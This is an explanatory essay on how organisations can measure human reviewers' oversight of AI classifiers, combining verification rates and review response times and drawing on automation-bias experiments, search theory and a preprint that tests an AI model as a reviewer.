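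People also differ in how fast they work. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* found typical response times of 15 to 35 seconds for reasoning questions, long enough that practically every answer involved some deliberation. The researchers expected large individual differences at that timescale and included a measure of each person's general speed, which turned out to matter. A ranking of reviewers by average time may therefore mostly reflect how fast they read.

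If an organisation assigns items to reviewers at random, difficulty should even out between them over a long enough period. It can also give several reviewers the same items, or compare each reviewer's times with their own earlier times on similar material. These steps make it less likely that a difference in difficulty will be mistaken for a difference in care, but a long review could still reflect hesitation or an interruption rather than care.

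### How long people take over wrong advice

Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, gave 100 people a simulated military task. A map showed friendly and enemy units, and participants had ten seconds to choose which friendly unit should engage which enemy. An automated aid recommended a pairing, which participants could follow or replace with another. They could first click a button to see the distances the recommendation was based on. In the main part of the experiment, the aid gave wrong advice on 40 of 200 trials.

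Participants took longer and made more mistakes when the advice was wrong. The head-start model would produce the same pattern. But it would be wrong to attribute the extra time to checking. The researchers had chosen two equal groups of participants with different variants of a gene that affects dopamine in the brain. When the advice was wrong, one group checked the distances more than twice as often as the other. That group was also more accurate (86.5% of decisions correct, against 75.4%) and slightly faster.

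So the people who consulted more evidence took less time. Perhaps the exact distances helped them decide quickly, while people who didn't ask for them spent several seconds judging distances by eye. The difference in time was only just statistically significant, and the researchers call for a larger replication. The ten-second limit also meant that nobody could take very long. Even so, a manager who assumed that longer reviews were more thorough would have been wrong about which group consulted more evidence.

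Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, found a similar effect in a much simpler task. Students classified shapes as nearer to a circle or an ellipse, with advice from an aid that was right 82% or 50% of the time. They were slower on difficult shapes and when the advice was wrong. They were also slower with the 50% aid, which was no better than chance, than with no aid. They may have spent the extra time considering advice they would have done better to ignore. An organisation that introduced a poor classifier could see the same rise in review time and mistake it for better oversight.

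### When a correct label saves time

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) tested automated labels with people whose job is to decide whether documents are classified, meaning that they contain official secrets. These reviewers compare each document with a written guide.

In the first experiment, 14 reviewers read 24 paragraphs of about ten lines each. Half the paragraphs had a correct label, a quarter had an incorrect one and a quarter had none. The researchers analysed response times only for paragraphs that the reviewers judged correctly.

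Correct labels from the model didn't save reviewers any time. The researchers suggest that the paragraphs were so short that reading the model's output took as much time as it saved. When the model wrongly labelled an unclassified paragraph as classified, reviewers took longer than they did with no label, probably because they read closely to make sure it contained nothing secret.

When the model made the more dangerous mistake of labelling a classified paragraph as unclassified, reviewers who judged the paragraph correctly took about as long as usual. But when a machine-learning model made this mistake and also displayed its supporting terms, reviewers identified 25% fewer classified paragraphs than they did without a label. A supervisor who watched for unusually long reviews would therefore have noticed the model's false alarms but not its misses. The times also exclude incorrect verdicts,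 so they can't show how long reviewers spent on the classified paragraphs they missed.

The second experiment used whole documents of 1 to 113 pages. The system highlighted relevant terms and linked them to rules in the guide. When the label on a classified document was correct, reviewers took 42% less time than without a label, and their accuracy doubled. The highlighting seems to have saved them a good deal of searching, so they made better decisions in less time.

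That result is tentative, because only seven people took part and the researchers didn't test it for statistical significance. The 42% again covers only correct verdicts. Someone who accepted a correct label without reading the document would have reached a correct verdict very quickly, so the figure may reflect skipped reading as well as efficient searching. On unclassified documents, correct labels made almost no difference to review time, possibly because a reviewer can stop after finding one secret but has to read to the end to be sure there are none.

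### Less effort when the AI is confident

In the first stage of the much larger fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements from Wikipedia as true or false, with a bonus of 35 cents for every correct answer. They saw an AI model's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements with an estimate of 80% were true.

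Participants spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement. They took about 40% less time when the AI rated a statement as certainly true than when it gave a probability of 50%. Clicks on the search link and reported use of outside sources followed a similar pattern.

This comparison alone doesn't prove that the AI's confidence caused the drop in effort. Results from the second stage suggest that the statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for people, so participants might have finished them sooner even without seeing the AI's estimate.

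The second stage dealt with this problem by randomly assigning which statements each participant judged with the AI's estimate on screen and which without it. The estimate reduced the average time by 3.7 seconds, from about 48.3 to 44.6, and the share of statements for which participants clicked the search link from about 42% to 37%. Agarwal and colleagues note that these effects are smaller than some earlier findings, including an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40%.

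The reduction depended on what the AI displayed:

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Change in time when participants saw it | Change in chance of being right from their own information |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 s | −2.7 points |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 s | +0.2 points |
| Above 75% | −7.0 s | −0.3 points |

Each row compares statements on which the AI was similarly confident, so differences in difficulty can't easily explain the result. The 7-second drop is therefore good evidence that people put in less effort because they saw a confident estimate.

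The last column is an estimate of how often participants would have been right without the AI's estimate, using only what they knew or found out themselves. On statements that the AI considered probably true, they spent 7 seconds less and this accuracy barely fell. On those it considered probably false, they spent 4.4 seconds less and it fell more. So the time people save is a poor guide to how much useful information they give up. The accuracy estimates rest on a model of how people form judgments, which makes them less certain than the times.

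The reduced effort may have been reasonable. If a well-calibrated AI is 95% sure, a search is unlikely to change the answer, and a participant paid for each correct answer has good reason to move on. When the AI was confident, participants would have been right more often if they had always agreed with it. Their extra time was much more useful when the AI was undecided. When its estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have given the right answer half the time.

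### Experiments that set the time

When people choose how long to take, the difficulty of the item affects both their time and their accuracy. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning how much time each person gets. Any differences in decision quality, apart from sampling error, must then come from the time allowed.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) uses this design to study anchoring, in which a person starts from the AI's answer and doesn't move far enough away from it. The paper draws on a theory by Falk Lieder and colleagues that people stop adjusting once they reach a plausible answer, because further adjustment takes effort. On that theory, anchoring can be a reasonable trade between time and accuracy. The theory also predicts that people with more time should be able to adjust further. To test this, the researchers gave participants different amounts of time in a first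 experiment, then used what they learned to design a way of allocating time in a second.

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, tested time pressure in luggage screening. Participants searched X-ray images without help, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one, and had as little as 4.5 seconds per image. Time pressure made decisions worse, and an aid reduced the harm only when its advice came after the person had made their own assessment. Earlier research had suggested that time pressure might improve results by making people rely more on a good aid, but it had no such benefit in either of the two experiments. People using an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

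These experiments support the claim that cutting review time causes worse decisions, which a log of freely chosen times cannot establish. A company that cuts the time allowed for each bag to a few seconds should therefore expect worse decisions. But a screener who chooses to take 5 seconds wouldn't necessarily do better by taking 10, because the image may already have clearly shown a pair of shoes. Extra time also won't help if the reviewer spends it waiting, which is a risk with any system that makes people wait before they can give a verdict.

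### How short is too short to have looked

Review response time is most useful when it is very short. Nobody can read a 500-word document in two seconds, so an analyst can set a minimum time below which the reviewer can't have taken in the evidence. A long review is less informative because it is consistent with almost any reviewer behavior.

Researchers in educational testing have developed this idea to deal with students who click through a test without trying, especially when the result doesn't count towards a grade. In 2005 Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong proposed a measure called response time effort, the share of questions on which a student spends at least a minimum time. They treated any faster answer as a rapid guess.

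The minimum time varies between questions because long ones take longer to read. It can be set by estimating the reading time from the length of the text, or by plotting everyone's times on the question. If many students are guessing, the plot often has a narrow peak at a few seconds and a broader, later peak from students who are working out the answer. The minimum is then set at the dip between the two peaks.

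Researchers then check whether the answers faster than the threshold are guesses. On a multiple-choice question with four options, these answers should be right about a quarter of the time, and slower answers clearly more often. If the fast answers are right 60% of the time, some came from students who knew the answer. Researchers can also compare the measure with students' own reports of how hard they tried.

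Suppose a moderator reviews a 120-word post. At four words a second, an ordinary pace for an adult, it takes 30 seconds to read. A fair floor on review time should assume a much faster reader, perhaps one who reads ten words a second and needs 12 seconds. A moderator who has never seen the post before and decides to keep it after 4 seconds has almost certainly not read all of it.

The minimum reading time works less well for a decision to remove the post. If the first sentence contains a death threat, 4 seconds is enough. A reviewer can usually justify "harmful" with one piece of evidence, but has to read the whole item to justify "harmless". The same applies to documents. Even a reviewer who could read ten words a second would need about 56 minutes to clear a 113-page document with 300 words per page, while one who finds a secret on page 2 may need only a few minutes.

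The check against chance also needs to change, because a reviewer who accepts every label is right as often as the classifier. Suppose a log contains 1,000 very fast verdicts, and the classifier's label was wrong in 50 of them. A reviewer who upheld every label without looking would be right 95% of the time. An analyst should instead compare how often the reviewer overrides wrong labels with how often they override correct ones. If both rates are 2%, the fast verdicts give no evidence that the reviewer could tell wrong labels from correct ones. If the reviewer overrides 60% of the wrong labels and 2% of the correct ones, they are seeing something useful in that short time, and the floor is too high.

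This test requires items with known right answers, such as seeded errors. It also needs a fair number of wrong labels among the fast verdicts, since 2% of 50 is a single case.

A time limit alone may catch little inattention, as Zhang and colleagues' shape experiment shows. They discarded about 0.9% of trials because the responses were either faster than 100 milliseconds, too fast for a considered reaction to the shape, or slower than 1.5 seconds. They also excluded 4 of the 36 students as not actively engaged in the task, based on accuracy rather than speed. These students were right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the usually reliable aid was wrong.

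### Fast experts and fixed floors

A minimum review time is harder to set when some reviewers are experienced. A moderator who has removed the same spam message fifty times will recognise it from the layout and doesn't need to read it again. A screener who has seen thousands of bags may quickly dismiss a familiar object that a trainee has to study. A minimum based on trainees' times would flag these reviewers for working quickly, even though their speed comes from experience.

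People can also become faster with a little practice. In the first stage of the fact-checking experiment, participants had sped up by the time they had judged about 25 statements, and may have become slightly more accurate. An employer should therefore expect review times to fall over someone's first weeks whether that person is learning or losing interest.

A minimum review time should depend on how long the evidence takes to examine, rather than on how long colleagues usually take. A rule that flags the fastest 5% of reviews will always flag 5%, even if every reviewer has looked properly. Physical limits are more defensible. If a 40-second video can't be played faster than double speed, nobody can have watched it all in under 20 seconds.

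The analyst should also confirm that the reviewer could not see the evidence before the clock started. If the queue shows the first 50 words of each post, a reviewer may have read all of a short post before opening it, and a 1-second review would be reasonable. A floor catches only the reviews that fall below it, so a moderator who knows that the floor is 12 seconds can open a post, wait 13 seconds without reading it, and press "keep".

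## How the two measures combine and why they can disagree

Suppose Priya and Tom each oversee 1,000 posts that a classifier has labelled, and 50 of the labels are wrong. Priya opens 800 posts and spends 5 seconds on each. Tom opens 200 and spends 20 seconds on each. Priya's verification rate is four times Tom's, but her review response time is a quarter of his. Each spends 4,000 seconds reviewing, or about 67 minutes. Who catches more errors depends on how the chance of finding an error grows with the time spent looking.

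### A formula for the detection rate

Search theory offers a simple answer. Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, traces the subject to the mathematician Bernard Koopman and his colleagues, who worked on finding submarines for the US Navy during the Second World War. In their basic model, a searcher who hasn't yet found the target has the same chance of finding it in each new second. For a reviewer looking at a wrongly labelled post, the chance of finding the error within *t* seconds is then

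s(t) = 1 − exp(−t/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is 20 seconds, a reviewer finds 22% of errors within 5 seconds, 63% within 20 and 86% within 40. The first seconds are the most productive because the error is still there to find.

If a reviewer opens a share *v* of the posts at random and spends *t* seconds on each, then

detection rate = v × s(t)

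Priya's detection rate is 0.8 × 0.221 = 17.7%, so she catches an average of 8.8 of the 50 errors. Tom's is 0.2 × 0.632 = 12.6%, so he catches an average of 6.3. Priya catches more because the first few seconds spent on a post are the most likely to reveal an error, and she spends all her time on those. On these assumptions, the best use of 4,000 seconds would be to open every post for 4 seconds, which would catch an average of 9.1 errors.

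But a reviewer has to read a post before finding an error in it. Suppose reading takes the first 4 seconds of each inspection, and only the remaining time counts as search. Priya then searches each post for 1 second and catches 2.0 errors, while Tom searches each for 16 seconds and catches 5.5. A reviewer with 4,000 seconds would now catch the most errors by inspecting about 260 posts for just over 15 seconds each, which is close to what Tom does.

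Tom may also have some idea of where the errors are. If his 200 posts contain 60% of the errors, he can find up to 30, and he catches 19.0 without the reading delay.

| Errors caught, of 50 | Priya (80% for 5 s) | Tom (20% for 20 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose posts at random | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Both choose at random, and the first 4 s go on reading | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Tom's posts hold 60% of the errors, no reading delay | 8.8 | 19.0 |

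Tom doesn't need to be that good at choosing posts. Without the reading delay, he matches Priya if his 200 posts contain 14 of the errors, compared with the 10 he would expect by chance.

The formula also shows that the same percentage rise in each measure can have different effects on the number of errors caught. Doubling the verification rate doubles the errors caught, as long as the extra posts are as likely to be misclassified as the others. Without the reading delay, doubling the review time from 5 to 10 seconds multiplies the errors caught by 1.8, and doubling it from 60 to 120 seconds adds only 5%. With the delay, going from 5 to 10 seconds multiplies the errors caught by more than five, because the search time rises from 1 second to 6.

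In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) described the exponential curve as fairly realistic for many military searches, but he saw definite drawbacks elsewhere and extended the theory to other curves. Review differs from the basic model in at least one way, since some errors are much easier to see than others. Richardson mentions related work on searches in which the searcher's detection rate is uncertain.

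Suppose half the errors take an average of 5 seconds to find and the other half take 50. Without the reading delay, Priya would catch 14.5 errors and Tom 6.6. Priya would catch 12.6 of the 25 easy errors but miss 23 of the 25 hard ones. If the hard errors do the most harm, her total is misleading.

The formula also assumes that a reviewer spends the full time on every post they open. In practice, a reviewer who sees that a label is wrong can stop looking. If κ is 20 seconds, a reviewer willing to spend up to 20 seconds on a post would spend an average of 12.6 seconds on a wrongly labelled one and 20 seconds on a correctly labelled one. Their average review time would therefore fall if the classifier got worse, even though they were just as willing to look.

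### How long an item deserves

Priya and Tom each give every post they open the same amount of time. A sensible reviewer would spend longer on posts that are more likely to be wrong. Koopman (1957) worked out how to divide search effort in this way. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, applies the result to people who check the work of AI systems.

The calculation needs four quantities:

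- q, the chance that the item is wrong, as the reviewer believes it to be;
- c, the cost of a missed error, counted as the time that someone will later spend dealing with it;
- R, the cost of repairing an error that the reviewer finds, also counted as time;
- κ, the average time it takes to find an error.

The expected cost of checking an item for *t* seconds is the checking time plus the cost of any error, whether the reviewer finds it or not:

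t + q × [s(t) × R + (1 − s(t)) × c]

Finding an error saves c − R, because the reviewer pays for a repair instead of somebody paying later for the consequences. After *t* seconds, the chance of finding an error in the next second is about q × exp(−t/κ) / κ. Another second of checking is worth its cost as long as

q × (c − R) × exp(−t/κ) / κ > 1

At the start, *t* is zero and the exponential term equals 1, so checking is worth starting only if q is greater than κ / (c − R). Lijo calls this threshold error rate q†. If q is above the threshold, the reviewer should stop when the two sides are equal, which happens at

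t = κ × ln(q / q†)

Suppose a moderator takes an average of 10 seconds to find an error and 30 seconds to repair it. A missed error takes 1,030 seconds to resolve, about 17 minutes, because the user appeals and a second moderator must investigate. The threshold is 10 / (1,030 − 30) = 1%, so the moderator should accept a post with a 0.5% chance of being wrong without opening it. The moderator should spend 10 × ln 2 = 6.9 seconds checking a post with a 2% chance of being wrong, and 10 × ln 20 = 30.0 seconds if the chance is 20%. Above the threshold, each tenfold rise in the chance of error adds 23 seconds.

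Lijo points out that the moderator misses one error in every 100 posts whether the error rate is 2% or 20%, because the longer check at 20% exactly makes up for the larger number of errors. So if an upgrade cuts the error rate of the worst posts from 20% to 5%, the moderator should spend 16 seconds on each instead of 30 and will miss as many errors as before. A supervisor who saw review times fall by almost half after such an upgrade would have no reason to suspect carelessness.

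This exact balance depends on the exponential curve and on the reviewer committing to a fixed time. Lijo calculates that if the reviewer stops at the first error, slightly fewer errors get through when the error rate is high. The logarithmic rule also fails with other detection curves. For any detection curve, however, a reviewer who lowers their estimate of an item's error rate never has reason to spend longer on that item.

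The rule also ignores the time it takes to open a post. Richardson lists how to account for switching between search areas among the problems that search theorists had yet to solve in general, but the calculation is easy for a single post. If the moderator needs 4 seconds to read a post before they can start looking for an error, the check must save at least 4 seconds overall. That raises the threshold from 1% to about 2.2%, so posts with a 2% error rate are no longer worth opening. A moderator should spend about 12 seconds, including the reading, on a post just above the new threshold. A sensible reviewer therefore either skips a post or checks it carefully, and a log full of 5-second reviews suggests that something is wrong.

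### Whose costs the reviewer counts

The moderator in the example counts the full 1,030 seconds that other people lose to a missed error. A moderator who cares only about their own time might count only the 130 seconds they would spend talking to a supervisor. Their threshold would then be 10 / (130 − 30) = 10%, so they would skip every post with a 2% error rate and spend only 6.9 seconds on those with a 20% error rate. They would be overseeing the classifier badly from the organisation's point of view, even though their beliefs about it would be correct.

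Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) study this conflict in a similar model in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker can do a task manually, delegate it to an AI without checking, or delegate it and verify the result. The worker chooses the option that suits them best, while the employer gains or loses from the outcome. Verification follows the same kind of exponential curve, and some workers are better at it than others. Those who are bad at finding errors gain little from looking, so they may rationally delegate without checking, which can leave the employer worse off than without AI.

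In the model, a slight difference in skill can also determine whether a worker does the task by hand or delegates it. Two workers' logs could therefore look very different even if their attitudes were similar. Huang and colleagues found that the switch becomes more gradual when they add a cost that rises steeply with the amount of delegation, so it is unclear how abrupt it would be in a real workplace.

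They also show how to estimate the model's quantities from logged times, using data on clinicians who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's output. In their worked example of one clinician and 38 cases, the clinician took about a third less time per case with the AI. By their calculation, verification took up 91% of the remaining time, yet the clinician detected only an estimated 9% of the AI's errors.

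The 9% is weak evidence that long reviews can catch very little, because it depends on a difference of one case. The AI alone got 14 of the 38 cases right, and the clinician with the AI got 15. If the clinician had got 17 right, the same calculation would have given 28%. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to connect data to the model, and don't claim it validates the model. The exercise does show how many cases with known answers an organisation would need to estimate κ for each of its reviewers.

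### When fewer inspections raise the average time

Suppose the moderator whose threshold is 1% oversees 1,000 posts. Half have a 2% chance of being misclassified and half have a 20% chance, so there are about 110 errors. At first, the moderator knows these rates. After a few good weeks, they come to believe that the classifier errs only a third as often as it does, though the true rates haven't changed.

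| | Moderator believes the true rates | Moderator believes a third of the true rates |
|---|---|---|
| Time on each post with a 2% error rate | 6.9 s | not opened |
| Time on each post with a 20% error rate | 30.0 s | 19.0 s |
| Verification rate | 100% | 50% |
| Average review response time | 18.4 s | 19.0 s |
| Errors caught, of 110 | 100 | 85 |

Every post now gets less time than before, but the average review response time has gone up because the moderator no longer opens the posts that used to get 6.9 seconds, and those short reviews have dropped out of the average. A manager who watched only review times would conclude that the moderator was being slightly more careful, even though total review time has fallen from 5.1 hours to 2.6. The extra 15 missed errors will take up about 4.2 hours more of other people's time than repairing them would have taken, so the moderator's overconfidence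 wastes time overall.

This is a selection effect. The average covers only the items that the reviewer selected, so a change in the selection can hide or reverse a change in how they treat each item. The average can also fall when scrutiny rises. Suppose the moderator with the mistaken belief learns that missed errors do three times as much harm as they had thought. Their threshold falls to a third of its previous value, and they go back to opening every post. They spend 11 more seconds on each post they were already opening, but their average review time falls from 19.0 seconds to 18.4 because it includes the short reviews again. Adding the same time to each of those posts is a general feature of the exponential model. *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022) proves that a searcher with more time should spread the extra time evenly over the area they have already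 searched.

The two measures can also fall together. Suppose the error rates are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale from 1% to 20%, so that there are as many posts between 1% and 2% as between 10% and 20%. If the moderator knows the rates, they open essentially all the posts, for an average of 15.0 seconds each. If they believe the rates are a third of their true values, they open 63% of the posts, for an average of 9.5 seconds each, and both measures correctly show that they are checking less. In the example with two kinds of post, the average rose because so many posts were only just worth opening. An analyst therefore needs to know how doubtful the items were, as well as how many the reviewer opened and for how long.

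Something similar probably happened to the radio astronomers whose reviewing time per candidate nearly doubled after a classifier began to hide the candidates it had classified with high confidence. By then, the classifier was filtering out 80–90% of all candidates. *A Machine Learning Classifier for Fast Radio Burst Detection at the VLBA* suggests that the remaining candidates needed more thought and may have been more ambiguous or more interesting. Here software made the selection, but the effect on the average is the same. The evidence is confounded, because a policy change had also reduced the number of observing jobs and the team had redesigned the review website between the two surveys.

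### The reviewer's beliefs and the true error rate

Nobody can tell from the log's verification rate and review response time whether the moderator's new belief is mistaken. If the classifier had really improved, to error rates of 0.67% and 6.7%, a well-informed moderator would have opened the same half of the posts for the same 19.0 seconds. That would have been the right decision, since only about 8 errors would have got through, compared with 10 before the improvement. When the belief is mistaken, 25 get through.

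*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) examines the same problem in search theory. An optimal search plan has the highest chance of success according to the searcher's beliefs about where the target is. Hong proves that such a plan's true chance of success can be lower than another plan's, and can stay lower throughout the search.

One of Hong's examples has only two locations to search. If the searcher is 90% sure that the target is in the first location, the optimal plan begins by searching only there, for about 2.2 times the average time it takes to find a target. If the target is in the second location, the true chance of finding it during that time is zero, even though the searcher is following the optimal plan.

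Hong also proves that the true chance of success approaches 100% if the search goes on long enough, because the searcher eventually looks everywhere. This is of little help to an organisation with a queue of posts, because a moderator who accepts a post without looking at it moves on to the next one and seldom comes back.

### What happened when researchers counted both

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, logged both how much people opened and how long they spent on it. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as a personnel manager and pick the best five of ten applicants for a job. A dashboard's overview page showed a suitability rating for each applicant. Participants could choose from these ratings alone or open a page on each applicant, then more detailed pages on education, abilities and personality, and finally an interview transcript. Each participant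 did this for two jobs and had up to ten minutes for each.

The researchers had planted three wrong ratings in each task. Two applicants were rated highly despite not meeting an essential requirement, and one was rated too low because the dashboard had not recognised an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' pages.

One group learned only how the dashboard worked. A second group also read a warning that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all relevant information. A third group learned that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to justify it, but this had no significant effect on how much they checked. The table compares the first two groups on the first task.

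| First task | No warning | Warned about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened | 8.3 | 15.2 |
| Time on detailed pages | 48 s | 74 s |
| Time on applicants' main pages | 234 s | 121 s |
| Suitable applicants chosen, of 5 | 4.1 | 4.4 |

The warned participants opened nearly twice as many detailed pages as the unwarned participants but spent about half as long on the main pages. In total, they spent about 231 seconds on everything below the overview, compared with about 310 for the unwarned participants. We might conclude from the times alone that the warning had made people careless, but we would conclude from the page counts alone that it had worked.

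The difference in detailed pages was statistically significant, but the difference in time was not. The 121 seconds also calls for caution because times varied greatly within each group, and on the second task the gap on the main pages shrank to 244 seconds against 285. The warned group also opened slightly more main pages than the unwarned group on the first task, so its short time on them is odd. The study's evidence that a warning makes people open more pages is therefore stronger than its evidence that a warning makes them spend less time.

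Both measures were related to the quality of the decision. On the first task, the number of applicants chosen correctly had a correlation of 0.49 with the number of detailed pages opened and 0.43 with the time spent on them. On the second task, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.28. The correlations were slightly stronger for pages opened than for time, but the differences are too small to mean much in a sample of this size.

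The warning nevertheless didn't lead to significantly better choices. One possible reason, as in the spacecraft simulation, is that more able or conscientious people both checked more and chose better. Kupfer and colleagues measured conscientiousness with a short questionnaire and adjusted some comparisons for it, but this can't rule out other differences between people. The task also left little room for improvement, because every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average. The experiment can't show whether more checking would have helped with a harder task.

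Another comparison in the same experiment shows why an analyst has to account for how much there is to read. Half the participants saw one overall score for each applicant on the overview page, and half saw three separate ratings. Those who saw one score made choices about as good as the others' but spent less time on the overview in the first task, 106 seconds compared with 181. They may have found a single score uninformative and moved on, or they may just have had less to read.

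### An AI reviewer that checked everything or nothing

Lijo tested the optimal-checking rule with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer. The model checked short briefs, each containing nine figures from companies' quarterly accounts. It could use a tool to look up one line of a company's statement at a time, so nine lookups covered everything. Under the instructions, a lookup took 3 minutes and an error that reached the client wasted 10 hours. Checking all nine lines would therefore take 27 minutes and save time on average if more than 27 / 600 = 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

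In 120 of the reviews, Lijo told the model the true error rate. The average number of lookups rose with the logarithm of that rate, as the rule predicts. But in 96% of these reviews, the model made either no lookups or all nine. When the error rate was 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of them, and at 10% or more, it checked every line in all of them.

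At 5%, the average was about five lookups, but hardly any reviews had close to that number. Partial checks were a reasonable option for the model, because a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors in a separate part of the experiment. But they would have saved at most a few minutes per brief, so the all-or-nothing approach wasted little time.

Another part of the experiment tested the effect of a mistaken belief about the error rate. The true rate was 30%, but the model's instructions gave it as 3%. The average number of lookups fell by 7.2, and the model made none in 29 of the 40 reviews. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate.

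The 11 reviews with at least one lookup averaged nearly seven. So most of the fall came from reviews with no lookups, and only a small part came from fewer lookups in the rest. An analyst who counted lookups only in reviews that had at least one would have seen a drop from about nine to seven and missed most of the change.

This is a single-author preprint about one AI model, and it provides no direct evidence about people. The model was given the costs in its instructions and could do the calculations, which few human reviewers can. Lijo used Claude to help design and run the experiment and to write the paper.

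### Analysing the two decisions separately

A reviewer first decides whether to open an item and then, if they do, how long to spend on it. Statisticians handle data like this with a two-part model. For a moderation team, the first part would use a post's label, the classifier's confidence, the post's length and the week to estimate the chance that a reviewer opens it. The second part, fitted only to the opened posts, would use the same information to estimate the logarithm of the review response time.

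Using logarithms stops a few very long reviews from dominating the result and lets differences be read as percentages. If the second part gives a coefficient of −0.2 for a week, reviews of similar posts took about 18% less time that week.

The adjustment for difficulty is essential. In the example with two kinds of post, the typical time on a logarithmic scale (the geometric mean) rises 32%, from 14.4 seconds to 19.0, when the moderator becomes overconfident. Taking logarithms therefore makes the selection effect look worse. But among posts with the same 20% error rate, the time falls 37%, from 30.0 seconds to 19.0. The first part of the model shows that the moderator has also stopped opening the other half of the posts, so the two parts together describe the change correctly.

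An item's difficulty is harder to measure than its length. The analyst could estimate it from the classifier's confidence or from the average time other reviewers spent on the same item, but not from the reviewer's own time, because that is what the analyst is trying to explain.

An analyst who reports a change in time should also say which average they used. Lijo demonstrates this with data from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, on 16 programmers who completed 246 tasks with or without AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI by the geometric average, which comes from analysing logarithms, and 24% longer by the ordinary average. Both figures are correct. They differ because the times with AI were more spread out, which raises the ordinary average more than the geometric one. The ordinary average is more useful to a manager who wants to know how many hours a team will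 need.

Reviews by the same person aren't independent. We can learn a good deal about four moderators from a thousand of their reviews, but much less about moderators in general. In Lijo's simulation of 16 workers with 15 tasks each, a method that treated the tasks as independent gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 88% of the time. Intervals from a method that left out one worker at a time contained it 95% of the time.

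### Forcing some inspections at random

A two-part model can adjust only for differences that the log records. Suppose a moderator opens posts from accounts they remember as troublesome. Those posts may also take longer to judge, and nothing in the log identifies them. The economist James Heckman developed a correction for this kind of selection. In practice, it works well only if the analyst has a variable that affects whether the reviewer opens an item but not how long the review takes, and such a variable is hard to find in ordinary records.

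An organisation can make average review times more comparable over time by having the software pick a random sample of items, say 5%, that the reviewer must open. The reviewer chooses which of the rest to open. Because the sample is random, its mix of easy and difficult items stays the same from month to month, apart from sampling error. The average time spent on the sample therefore can't rise just because the reviewer has stopped opening the easy items.

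In the moderator example, the average time on forced inspections would start at 18.4 seconds, since the moderator was opening everything anyway. After becoming overconfident, the moderator would still spend 19.0 seconds on the posts with a 20% error rate but would close the others almost at once. The average for the forced sample would fall to about 9.5 seconds, while the average for the posts they chose to open would stay at 19.0. With 1,000 posts, the forced sample would contain 50. If review times had a standard deviation of 15 seconds, the average of those 50 would have a standard error of about 2 seconds. That is precise enough to show a 9-second drop, but confirming a 2-second drop would take several weeks of data.

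The log should record forced and chosen inspections separately, because counting forced ones would raise the verification rate without any change in what the reviewer chooses to inspect. Response times for forced inspections show how the reviewer treats items they would have skipped, which may differ from how they would have treated those items if they had chosen to look. Reviewers who are told which inspections are forced may take more care over them, so the software should open both kinds in the same way and record the difference only in the log.

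## Whether an inspection finds the error

Even a random sample of forced inspections shows only which items a reviewer opened and for how long. The formula linking time to detection assumes that each second of looking gives the reviewer some chance of finding an error. Researchers can test that assumption when they know which automated decisions are wrong.

### Looking without taking in

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested it in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, using the same simulated spacecraft as Bahner and colleagues. (Rieger and Manzey's later paper on time pressure has the same main title.) In the first experiment, 42 engineering students worked with an automated aid and 14 worked without one. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours and then got one wrong.

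Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Eleven of them had first opened every reading they needed to tell that it was wrong. Among the students without an aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly, so the readings were clear enough for trained people who had to work out the answer themselves. Loft reports that people searching for conflicts between aircraft also made more errors with a wrong aid than with no aid.

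When the diagnosis was false, the students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who followed the diagnosis spent the same time as usual. The two groups had spent similar times per reading on the earlier, correct diagnoses, so those times could not have predicted which students would miss the error.

The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In their view, the students still routinely clicked on readings but had stopped paying attention to the values. They doubt that the students noticed the contradiction and dismissed it, because the training was thorough and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis.

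Slower reading would not necessarily have helped. A student who notices that a tank level doesn't fit the diagnosis has a reason to stop and think, so the extra seconds may have come after the discovery. If an instructor had told the other students to spend five seconds on each reading, they might just have clicked more slowly.

The experiment also allows a comparison of whole reviews across its three kinds of aid. Students whose aid would carry out the repair for them took about 21 seconds to settle on a diagnosis, compared with about 28 seconds in the two groups whose aids did less. In the faster group, 5 of 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 6 of 14 and 7 of 14 in the slower groups. The faster group therefore did no worse, although the groups are too small to prove that speed made no difference.

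Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested the explanation in a further experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation* (2010). They stopped the simulation as soon as each of 88 students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had opened and how the values related to each other. Of the eleven students who had accepted the diagnosis, six had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other five had opened everything, but four of them seem not to have taken in what they saw. The fifth presumably noticed the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway.

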